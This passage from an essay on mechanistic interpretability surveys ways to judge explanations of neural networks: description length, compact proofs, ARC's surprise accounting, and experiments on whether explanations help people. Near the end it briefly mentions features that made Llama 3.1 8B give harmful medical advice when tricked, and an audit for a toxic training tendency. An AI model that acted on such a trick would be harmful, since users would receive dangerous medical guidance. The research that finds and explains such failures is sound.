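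The same could happen when somebody fits a transcoder to a network, groups the transcoder's features into supernodes and has another language model label the groups. The transcoder and the language model also need explaining. A researcher can use their results without understanding how they work, just as she can use a grouping of gates without knowing who thought of it, but she has to test the supernodes on the original network. If she predicts the effect of changing one supernode and confirms it by making the change in the original network, it no longer matters much that an opaque program suggested the supernode.

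## Measuring an explanation by its length and by what it leaves unexplained

A researcher who has sorted a network's parts into tidy groups may wrongly feel that she understands it. Several research teams have tried to replace that feeling with a numerical measure. Most of their measures count both the length of the explanation and how much of the system's behaviour it leaves unexplained.

### A short recipe for a long result

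Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Students learn to understand that code, but nobody understands the millions of weights that training produces. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the architecture, the goal and the learning rule have short descriptions, but that the weights may have none.

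Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference with games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. A few rules help a beginner, but however many she learns, learning the rest would still improve her play a lot. Lillicrap and Kording expect vision to resemble Go, because the world is full of facts that follow from no general law. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed networks.

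Someone who knows the recipe can build variants of the network, train them for other tasks and often find out why learning has stalled, but she can't explain why the trained network mistook a particular fox for a cat. The recipe is short only because it leaves out the training data, which are the source of most of what the network learns.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful version of this view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can already inspect everything about training. The theory they expect would predict coarse statistics of training and performance. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, so it would not replace an account of what the parts of one trained network do.

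### Counting bits

To ask whether a network has a short explanation, one needs a unit of length. The principle of *minimum description length* uses the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. It treats an explanation E of some data D as part of a message from which a receiver must be able to reconstruct the data exactly:

$$L = L(E) + L(D \mid E)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors.

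For illustration, suppose that a network answers yes or no to each of 1,024 inputs. Ten bits are enough to pick out one input, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so each wrong answer costs ten bits to correct. Three explanations might then compare as follows:

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Wrong answers | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Loose rule | 20 | 60 | 600 | 620 |
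| Good rule | 80 | 4 | 40 | 120 |

The loose rule is the shortest to state and is right 94 per cent of the time, but with its exceptions included, its description is five times as long as the good rule's. If the network's answers were random, any short rule would be wrong about half the time, and the lookup table would be the shortest complete description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) applied description length to sparse autoencoders. A description that uses few features at a time can still be long, because it must also specify which features are active. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 20 are active at each token. Identifying each active feature takes 14 bits and recording its strength might take 8, so the description takes 440 bits per token. A second autoencoder with about a million features might need only 17 at a time, but identifying each one takes 20 bits, so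 the description grows to 476 bits. If both leave the same errors, the first gives the shorter description even though it uses more features at once.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by what someone could prove with them. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on about 99.9 per cent of inputs.

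Gross and colleagues worked out from the weights how the networks do this. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the answer. If the input is 59, 59, 60, 59, the single 60 still gets slightly more than half of the attention.

They then used this account to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent takes no work. An explanation is useful if it leads to a short proof that still guarantees a high accuracy.

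The first shortcut uses the way attention mixes its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on a mixture of them. To cover the input 20, 63, 5, 40, it is enough to check inputs made up of 63, 20 and 40 and inputs made up of 63, 5 and 40, always with 40 last. Even shorter proofs do not try every value for the third number. Since small numbers get little attention, these proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group.

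| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed (average) | Operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Worst case for small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same without the averaging step | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column gives how many numbers somebody would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. Someone who only runs the network has to record 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion scores in total.

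The averaging step in the last two rows shows how understanding can tighten a guarantee. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f + g, where both depend on y. When y is 0, f is 5 and g is 0, and when y is 1, f is 0 and g is 5. The sum is always 5, but finding the two minima separately, which saves time, gives 0 + 0 = 0. If we know that g depends almost entirely on y, we can move its average for each y to f before taking the minima, and we get 5. Gross and colleagues knew which parts of the network varied in this way, and the guarantee doubled.

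Across 102 kinds of proof, shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained but guaranteed less. The relation is rough, since one proof that guaranteed 67.5 per cent left half as many numbers unexplained as the proof that guaranteed 70 per cent, but took twice as many operations.

A second result concerns faithfulness more directly. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, which is nearly true of all the networks but closer to true for some than for others. With the same kind of proof, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the assumption better. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. So a loose guarantee can be a sign that the explanation does not match the network's steps, even when nearly all the network's answers are right.

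### Errors that a proof can't ignore

A guarantee can also be loose because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If 100 errors of size 0.01 are each as likely to be positive as negative, their sum will typically be about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table of weights behind the attention scores separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. They also admit that the proofs gave them no essentially new insight into the networks.

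*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a follow-up study on networks that had learned group operations, which are abstract relatives of addition. The study found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for the same length of proof, but people had to write each proof by hand. The 2026 paper outlines how to derive a proof from a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from a single set of features. This gives a useful bound for a single MLP, but for a whole language model with 33 million weights, the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

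That proof uses only the strongest feature at each neuron, and the influence of the others counts as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplies only about 30 per cent of the total. The researchers added this error to the training objective, which raised the share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovers, up from 10 per cent. Attempting the proof therefore exposed a specific weakness in the fitted network that the researchers could correct.

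*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves less. It certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for every input within a bounded region around a given input. Like the certified limits on a transcoder's error, these statements hold only inside the region, so they don't guarantee anything about the network's overall performance.

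### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, supported the study by Gross and colleagues but doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the difficulty to proving how often 0 appears among the digits of π. Everyone expects one digit in ten to be a 0 because nobody knows of a pattern that would change this, but nobody can prove there isn't one. ARC therefore allows explanations that assume the only structure is what somebody has pointed out. The conclusions of such explanations are best guesses, which new evidence of structure can overturn. For the networks that pick the largest number, an estimate of this kind came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, though it comes with no guarantee.

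To judge such explanations, ARC adds up their surprise in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each answer carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

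First, the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so each answer is now less surprising, and the total falls to 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 107 bits. Next, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. Checking it adds 15 bits and reduces the surprise by only slightly more than that. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which takes another 7 bits to check. Together these patterns mean that one half always returns the opposite of the other, so the final OR always returns TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

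Surprise accounting differs from describing the circuit's answers as briefly as possible. The words "always TRUE" reproduce all 256 answers but don't explain why the circuit gives them. In surprise accounting, an explanation must make that regularity less surprising, given the circuit's structure. For memorised facts, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Forty bits for ten weights

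ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, uses these totals to define full understanding. Training selects a network from a vast number of possible ones, and one can measure in bits how selective it was. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than that number of bits.

The smallest case is a model with ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers and makes an error on about one input in 13,000. The researchers checked the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them (14 bits), compared two coefficients in each of four regions of the input (4 bits), and found that two coefficients almost cancel in each of two further regions (22 bits). From these facts they calculated the error rate almost exactly. The facts total about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection done by training, though it has no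 exact figure for that amount.

ARC believes that it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers could say what five of its sixteen hidden units do. One of them keeps track of the largest number so far, not counting the most recent one. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other eleven units are densely connected, and the researchers could not match them to units in the handmade network.

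ARC wants an explanation from which somebody can calculate how often the network is right. This standard is much stricter than the one behind attribution graphs, which leave part of each answer unexplained, in error terms. A person may still learn something true and useful from a graph that falls far short of ARC's standard.

### Explanations for a program to read

ARC has since concentrated on a more practical test, which *Competing with sampling* describes. An explanation passes if it lets a program estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random trials would in the same computing time. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million trials are enough to estimate the separate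 probabilities, whereas observing the disaster would take around 10¹⁸ trials.

An explanation could give a good estimate without explaining the network, just by stating the average. ARC therefore requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. It allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimating program has to use it.

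The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the spread of activity changes from layer to layer in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The calculation is simple for a single unit. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average activity is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a whole network, the units' inputs depend on one another and depart from bell curves, so the method also tracks these effects. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights, the method was in some cases more than 100 times better than sampling.

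Such a method can use the structure a trained network has learned only if somebody finds that structure first. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC concedes that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's executive director, distinguishes two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

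### What a bit count misses

A short description can be useless to a reader. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without training data from people. The rules of the games, the learning program and the random seed determine all its weights. The weights therefore have a short description, even though the network plays Go, which was Lillicrap and Kording's example of something that resists compression. But getting from that description to a move requires repeating the whole training. The description doesn't explain how the trained network plays, which is what Lillicrap and Kording were missing. ARC suggests combining the shortest program with a series of longer ones that take less time to run, which would at least count the work of using a description as well as its length.

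A readable explanation can also be longer than necessary. The adder's hierarchical description adds labels and a table to the flat list of gates. Nobody needs these additions to rebuild the circuit, but they make it easier to reason about. Worked examples in a textbook are redundant in the same way.

An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. "Eight full adders in a chain" is a short explanation only for somebody who already knows what a full adder is. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it, and handles the dependence on language by fixing one machine to run the programs. Changing the machine adds at most the length of a translation program. That hardly matters for billions of weights, but it could easily be much more than the length of a 23-bit explanation. Counting one bit for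 noticing an OR gate in ARC's circuit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. And if the optimistic conjecture that people can grasp a network's concepts is false, a language built from those concepts might give very short explanations that nobody could understand.

Even in a fixed language, no procedure can find the shortest program for every object. So when researchers fail to compress a network, there may be no short description, or they may not have found one.

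Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that understanding involves compression but deny that every compression is an explanation, since a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they judge explanations by several virtues, including accuracy, simplicity, precision and whether the explanation gives a causal mechanism. A worthless explanation can have some of these virtues on its own. An exact copy of a network is perfectly accurate, and a guarantee of "at least 0 per cent" is as simple as a guarantee can be. They approve of compact proofs because these test several virtues at once. A short proof requires a simple explanation, a tight bound requires an accurate and precise one, and a useful bound generally requires a causal mechanism. However, an explanation could have all four virtues and still be too difficult for any human to understand.

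### The premise that these measures test

The measures are mainly relevant to the second premise of the substitution objection, that a closely matching model must be about as complex as its target. They replace "closely" and "complex" with quantities that researchers can calculate. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, an explanation reduced the work of checking them by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. At that precision, the premise is false for those networks. Whether it holds for the network with 432 weights is still unknown, and nobody can yet calculate a useful figure for chatbots.

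Counting bits or operations does not address the third premise, that a person must understand the model, because the count does not measure whether anyone can understand the explanation. ARC largely concedes this in its later work, which plans for explanations that no person will understand. If that work succeeds, an engineer could use a program to estimate how often her network is likely to fail, but the program would be as opaque to her as the network. She would need good reasons to trust the program, and she still would not be able to say how the network works.

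## Experiments on whether people understand more

De Regt and Dieks define intelligibility relative to a person, so a researcher can't establish it by measuring the explanation alone. An explanation with few features or a short proof may be easier to use, but a researcher can confirm this only by having people try to use it. Asking them whether they understand isn't enough, because people are poor judges of their own understanding.

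### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as toilets, zips and locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students at Yale, but further experiments with other groups gave similar results. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, add that the illusion is larger than people's misjudgements of other abilities, such as how well they can recall a film or make an international phone call.

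*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists sometimes overestimate their understanding in the same way. The paper infers this from experiments on ordinary people, but interpretability researchers have reason to take it seriously, because someone reading a graph of labelled features may be able to name every feature and still not know what would happen if one of them stopped working.

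### Three tasks and a control group

Experimenters can test understanding with three kinds of task, which roughly match the three abilities that Crook and Kästner list:

- **Prediction.** Participants study an explanation, then say what the system will do on new inputs. How well they do is called simulatability.
- **Diagnosis.** The system makes a mistake and participants look for the cause. Experimenters can plant the cause beforehand, so that they know the right answer.
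- **Repair.** Participants propose a change. The experimenters make it and check whether the mistake disappears without new ones appearing.

Each task needs a control group that does not see the explanation. Suppose a network correctly names the animal in 90 per cent of photographs. Anyone who knows animals can predict its answers 90 per cent of the time just by naming the animal. A score of 90 per cent would therefore be no evidence that the explanation helped. The most informative photographs are the ones the network gets wrong. Ideally, another group receives a sham explanation, like the placebo in a drug trial.

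### Transparent formulas and larger networks

Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. In experiments with about 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants saw its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. When the formula made a large mistake, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to look at.

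Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how well people understand single units in nine networks that classify images. Participants saw some pictures that strongly activated a unit and some that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. In more than 120,000 answers, the researchers found no sign that larger networks, or networks trained on more data, were easier to understand. None was easier than InceptionV1, the old network in which Cammarata and colleagues found the curve detectors. The task covers what a unit responds to but not how the rest of the network uses the unit's output, so it tests knowledge of parts better than knowledge of a mechanism.

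*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 results on decisions that people made with AI assistance. About half of the results involved an explanation, and providing one did not significantly improve the decisions. Such explanations typically account for a single answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it, so these results don't directly test mechanistic models.

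### Telling early from late training

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features helped people with a task. They had trained the language model Qwen3 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. They rewarded the model for gaining territory and wanted to know how its play changed during training.

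They obtained hypotheses in two ways. For one set, they ran a sparse autoencoder over the text of the games, looked for features that became more or less active during training, and had a language model group similar features. For the other, language models summarised whole games and directly suggested what had changed during training. A typical hypothesis is that the player increasingly speaks like Napoleon.

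Each of the 32 participants saw five pairs of short extracts and chose which one in each pair came from later in training. They then saw the same five pairs again, this time with a hypothesis. Without one, they were right about 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. These are some of the results with one:

| Behaviour in the hypothesis | Source | Correct with hypothesis | Change in percentage points |
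|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres of influence | autoencoder | 100% | +52 |
| Focusing more on opposing Germany | summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Speaking like an emperor | autoencoder | 83% | +35 |
| Offering explicit exchanges | autoencoder | 46% | −2 |
| Proposing formal non-aggression pacts | autoencoder | 33% | −15 |
| Switching to foreign languages | autoencoder | 20% | −28 |
| Having less trouble with the game's controls | summaries | 0% | −48 |

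Seven of the twelve hypotheses from the autoencoder raised people's accuracy, and five lowered it. Only one of the six hypotheses from summaries, the one about Germany, raised it. With every hypothesis weighted equally, people were right about 49 per cent of the time when they had a hypothesis, practically the same as when they had none.

Yan and colleagues report that several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. A hypothesis can't help readers with pairs like these, and it may distract them from a cue that would have helped. Other behaviours were too subtle to recognise in a short extract.

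The results for individual hypotheses are unreliable. The 32 people each answered at most five questions with a hypothesis, which gives at most 160 answers, or about nine per hypothesis. Someone guessing on nine questions has about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least seven right, so one or two of the eighteen hypotheses could score this well by luck, and as many could score equally badly. The changes also appear to be measured from the same 48 per cent baseline for every hypothesis, although some pairs must have been easier than others. If so, a hypothesis tested on easy pairs will seem more helpful than it was.

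Three developers of the training environment rated the hypotheses without knowing the source of each. They judged 90 per cent of those from summaries helpful, 85 per cent of those from grouped features and 63 per cent of those from single features. Yet the hypotheses from summaries did worst when people had to use them. The comparison is not entirely fair to the summaries, which describe whole games, while the participants saw extracts of about 250 tokens and probably knew the game less well than the developers. Still, the result is a good reason not to substitute ratings for a test.

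Yan and colleagues also used features in their own diagnosis of a second training run, which had stopped improving. Its rewards roughly matched those of the successful run until the ninth batch of games, but one feature already differed at the sixth. This feature was active when the player correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game, which the failed run never learned to do. The diagnosis is plausible and useful, but nobody else searched for the cause without the features, so we can't tell how much time the features saved.

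The experiment measures whether people can use feature descriptions, which is only part of what they need to use a circuit. It does not test a mechanistic model of Qwen3, because the autoencoder was fitted to Gemma, a different language model, and Yan and colleagues used it to tag properties of the text that Qwen3 had written.

Yan and colleagues believe they ran the first study with people to test whether autoencoder features help with a practical task. Experiments that compare people given a circuit or an attribution graph with people given neither seem to be even rarer. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs with interventions, but those tests do not show whether a reader who did not help build a graph could use it to predict anything.

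### What an explanation is worth for a decision

A study in which an explanation does not help is hard to interpret, because the explanation may be useless, people may have failed to use it, or they may already have known the information in it. Guo and colleagues separate these possibilities by calculating how well a perfect reasoner could do.

They describe a decision by its possible actions a, the unknown state of the world s and a score u(a, s) for each combination. Someone who knows only how common each state is can expect at best R₀. Someone who also makes perfect use of the details x of each case can expect R_X:

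$$R_0 = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\right]$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. She scores 1 if she takes one from an ill patient, 0 if she takes one from a healthy patient, and, say, 0.5 if she takes none. Imagine that 40 per cent of patients are ill. If she knows nothing else, she does best to take no biopsies, and R₀ is 0.5. Now imagine that half the patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and that 70 per cent of those are ill, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A biopsy for every patient with a shadow gives an average score of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the X-ray is worth 0.1.

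This is the first of three values that Guo and colleagues calculate, and it gives an upper limit on the gain from an explanation before any experiment is run. The second is the part of that gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture. If the best possible score is 0.60 and doctors' own decisions contain enough information for a score of 0.58, an explanation of the X-ray can add at most 0.02. The third is what people actually gain when they receive the explanation.

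Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from a system's input and output cannot help a perfect reasoner, who could have worked it out already. It can help only people who miss some of the information in the data. The proof does not quite cover mechanistic explanations, because a network's activations also depend on its weights. They can therefore give someone who doesn't know the weights information that the input and output do not.

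Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting ten random words improved it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Without the random highlighting as a comparison, the experimenters could easily have credited all 10 points to the content of the real explanation.

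In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. None of four kinds of explanation improved accuracy by more than about one point. The calculation shows that this was because the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions did not already reflect. The experimenters could have found this out from a small pilot in which people saw no explanations.

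### An audit with a simulated person

Guo and colleagues then applied their method to sparse autoencoders. They trained two small networks, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless comments. The task was to read a prompt and its continuation and identify which network produced the continuation. This is a simple version of an alignment audit, in which investigators look for a harmful tendency that a network acquired in training. The explanation listed the one to five most important autoencoder features, each with a short description.

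For a perfect reasoner, the first three features provided nearly all the information available for the decision. The actual reader did much worse. Its accuracy did not change with one or two features, and rose by only 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five. The last two features added almost no information but still seem to have improved the reader's decisions, much as a redundant example can help a student.

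However, Guo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, make the decisions in place of people, and the same model had written the feature descriptions. So the audit shows that these features contain useful information, but not whether a human auditor would find it.

People can also make good decisions without understanding the system. A light that turns red whenever a network is about to fail could have a very high value in this framework, even though its user would know nothing about why the network fails. The framework measures whether an explanation is useful for a question chosen in advance. Someone who understands a system should also be able to answer questions that weren't chosen in advance, so a test of understanding needs a variety of them.

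### Are scientists' explanations illusions?

Shiffrin and colleagues extend the worry about explanatory depth to science as a whole. In an essay in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, they argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and they list nine overlapping illusions. Two are especially relevant to fitted models. One is believing that we understand the cause of something because a model predicts it well. The other is believing that we understand what we set out to understand when we actually understand something else. For example, someone may think she knows how memories form because she knows the anatomy of the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming them. A researcher who understands a transcoder and concludes that she understands the language model would be making the same mistake.

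A person can make good predictions and still explain them badly. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely. But his explanation in words would have given wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. This suggests that a good way to test any explanation is to change the problem a little and see whether the explanation still works.

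Even simple models are easy to misread. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families, both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But in Canada as a whole, French-speaking families had fewer (1.85 against 1.95), because most of them lived in Quebec, where families in both groups were smaller. Many people who see only the national figures will draw the wrong conclusion about the provinces, even though the arithmetic is easy to follow.

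The essay drew many replies. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, object that its standard for scientists is a complete causal account, which no one could ever have. They would ask whether someone's understanding is adequate for a purpose. They take Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study as a sign that understanding depends on the question, not on complete access to the mechanism. Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, similarly treat describing data, predicting new data and guiding interventions as separate achievements, and blame many illusions on confusion about which of these a study is meant to achieve.

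Structural understanding is knowing what pattern or organisation something has, while mechanistic understanding is knowing what produces it. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape. Kepler had learned something real about the orbits, and his description gave Newton something definite to explain. Similarly, a researcher who has sorted a network's features into families may have learned something real about its organisation. She has an illusion of understanding only if she thinks she also knows how the features produce the network's answers.

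Incomplete knowledge does not seem to be an illusion if the person knows that it is incomplete. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientists who treat every explanation as provisional and try to refute it know that their knowledge is incomplete. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, find the essay's general warning unobjectionable but too general to be very useful. A narrower definition of illusion makes the warning testable. An experimenter can ask people how many of twenty predictions they expect to get right, then have them make the predictions. The amount by which they overestimate their score measures the illusion, so someone who gets eleven right has an illusion if they expected eighteen but not if they expected eleven.

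Shiffrin and colleagues are more convincing about people who use a model for a purpose it doesn't suit. An engineer may understand a network well enough to forecast its usual behaviour, then use that understanding to decide on a repair without noticing that her purpose has changed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for AI safety.

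In *Is the “Theory-theory” of Understanding a Mistake?*, Myers and Chater (2026) go further than the essay by denying that understanding consists in having an internal theory at all. They propose an interactive account instead. If they are right, a researcher will learn little by asking people to write down their theory of a network, and more by watching what those people can do with it.

### When the reader is a language model

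Language models increasingly read the explanations. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label the features in a graph, a task that takes people a lot of time. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. A program finds the important features, groups those with similar patterns of influence and passes the groups to a language model, which describes them and checks its descriptions. The system reproduced an earlier study, done by people, of how a language model works out the capital of a state. It also found groups of features responsible for Llama 3.1 8B giving harmful medical advice in response to a trick. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested on 84 small circuits did a similar job.

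Whether a language model that can use an explanation thereby understands the target depends partly on what understanding is. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other uses the formula

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where t is the time and g is now the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and is right only 76 per cent of the time. If understanding consists in abilities, such as doing well on a test, the table has more of it. If it consists in having the right sort of model inside, the formula does, because it contains the relation between distance and time.

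On the first view, there is a good case that an AI reader's success counts. An AI that can use an attribution graph to predict what a network will do, find the cause of an error and fix it has all the abilities we would ask of a person. Chen and colleagues also allow that a person and an AI system may understand something as a unit, even if neither does alone. People already ask whether the scientific community understands a subject, although no single scientist knows all of it.

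The opposite view is that the explanation was meant for people. An engineer who asks a language model what a graph means gets an answer from another large trained network, so the substitution objection applies again, this time to the reader. Because an answer is always available, she may also come to feel that she understands the graph. Shiffrin and colleagues suspect that easy access to search engines and AI systems contributes to the illusion of explanatory depth in this way.

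Tests with language models do not reliably predict how people will do. Before their study with volunteers, Yan and colleagues gave three language models the same kind of task. Of the 29 hypotheses from grouped features, 26 significantly improved the language models' accuracy, far more than with people. The hypothesis about foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 percentage points, but people did 28 points worse with it. The language models judged more pairs of extracts, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a researcher who had tested only language models would have concluded that this hypothesis was easy to use.

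Yan and colleagues also gave ten of the hypotheses to an untrained copy of Qwen3 as advice before it played. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this increase as statistically significant, but it falls just short of significance on a standard test, given ten games in each condition and the spread they report. If the effect is real, a language model can act on advice derived from features, and its score can improve without anyone understanding the advice.

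How much a person needs to understand about a network depends on what she needs the explanation for. An engineer who only wants to remove a fault can let an AI that interprets the network find it, then test the repaired network herself. An official deciding whether the network is safe to release can't test every situation, so she must judge whether the AI's account is a good reason to trust the network in the situations she can't test. An experimenter could measure how much understanding the official gains from the AI by letting her work with it for a week, then taking it away and asking her to predict what the network will do next.
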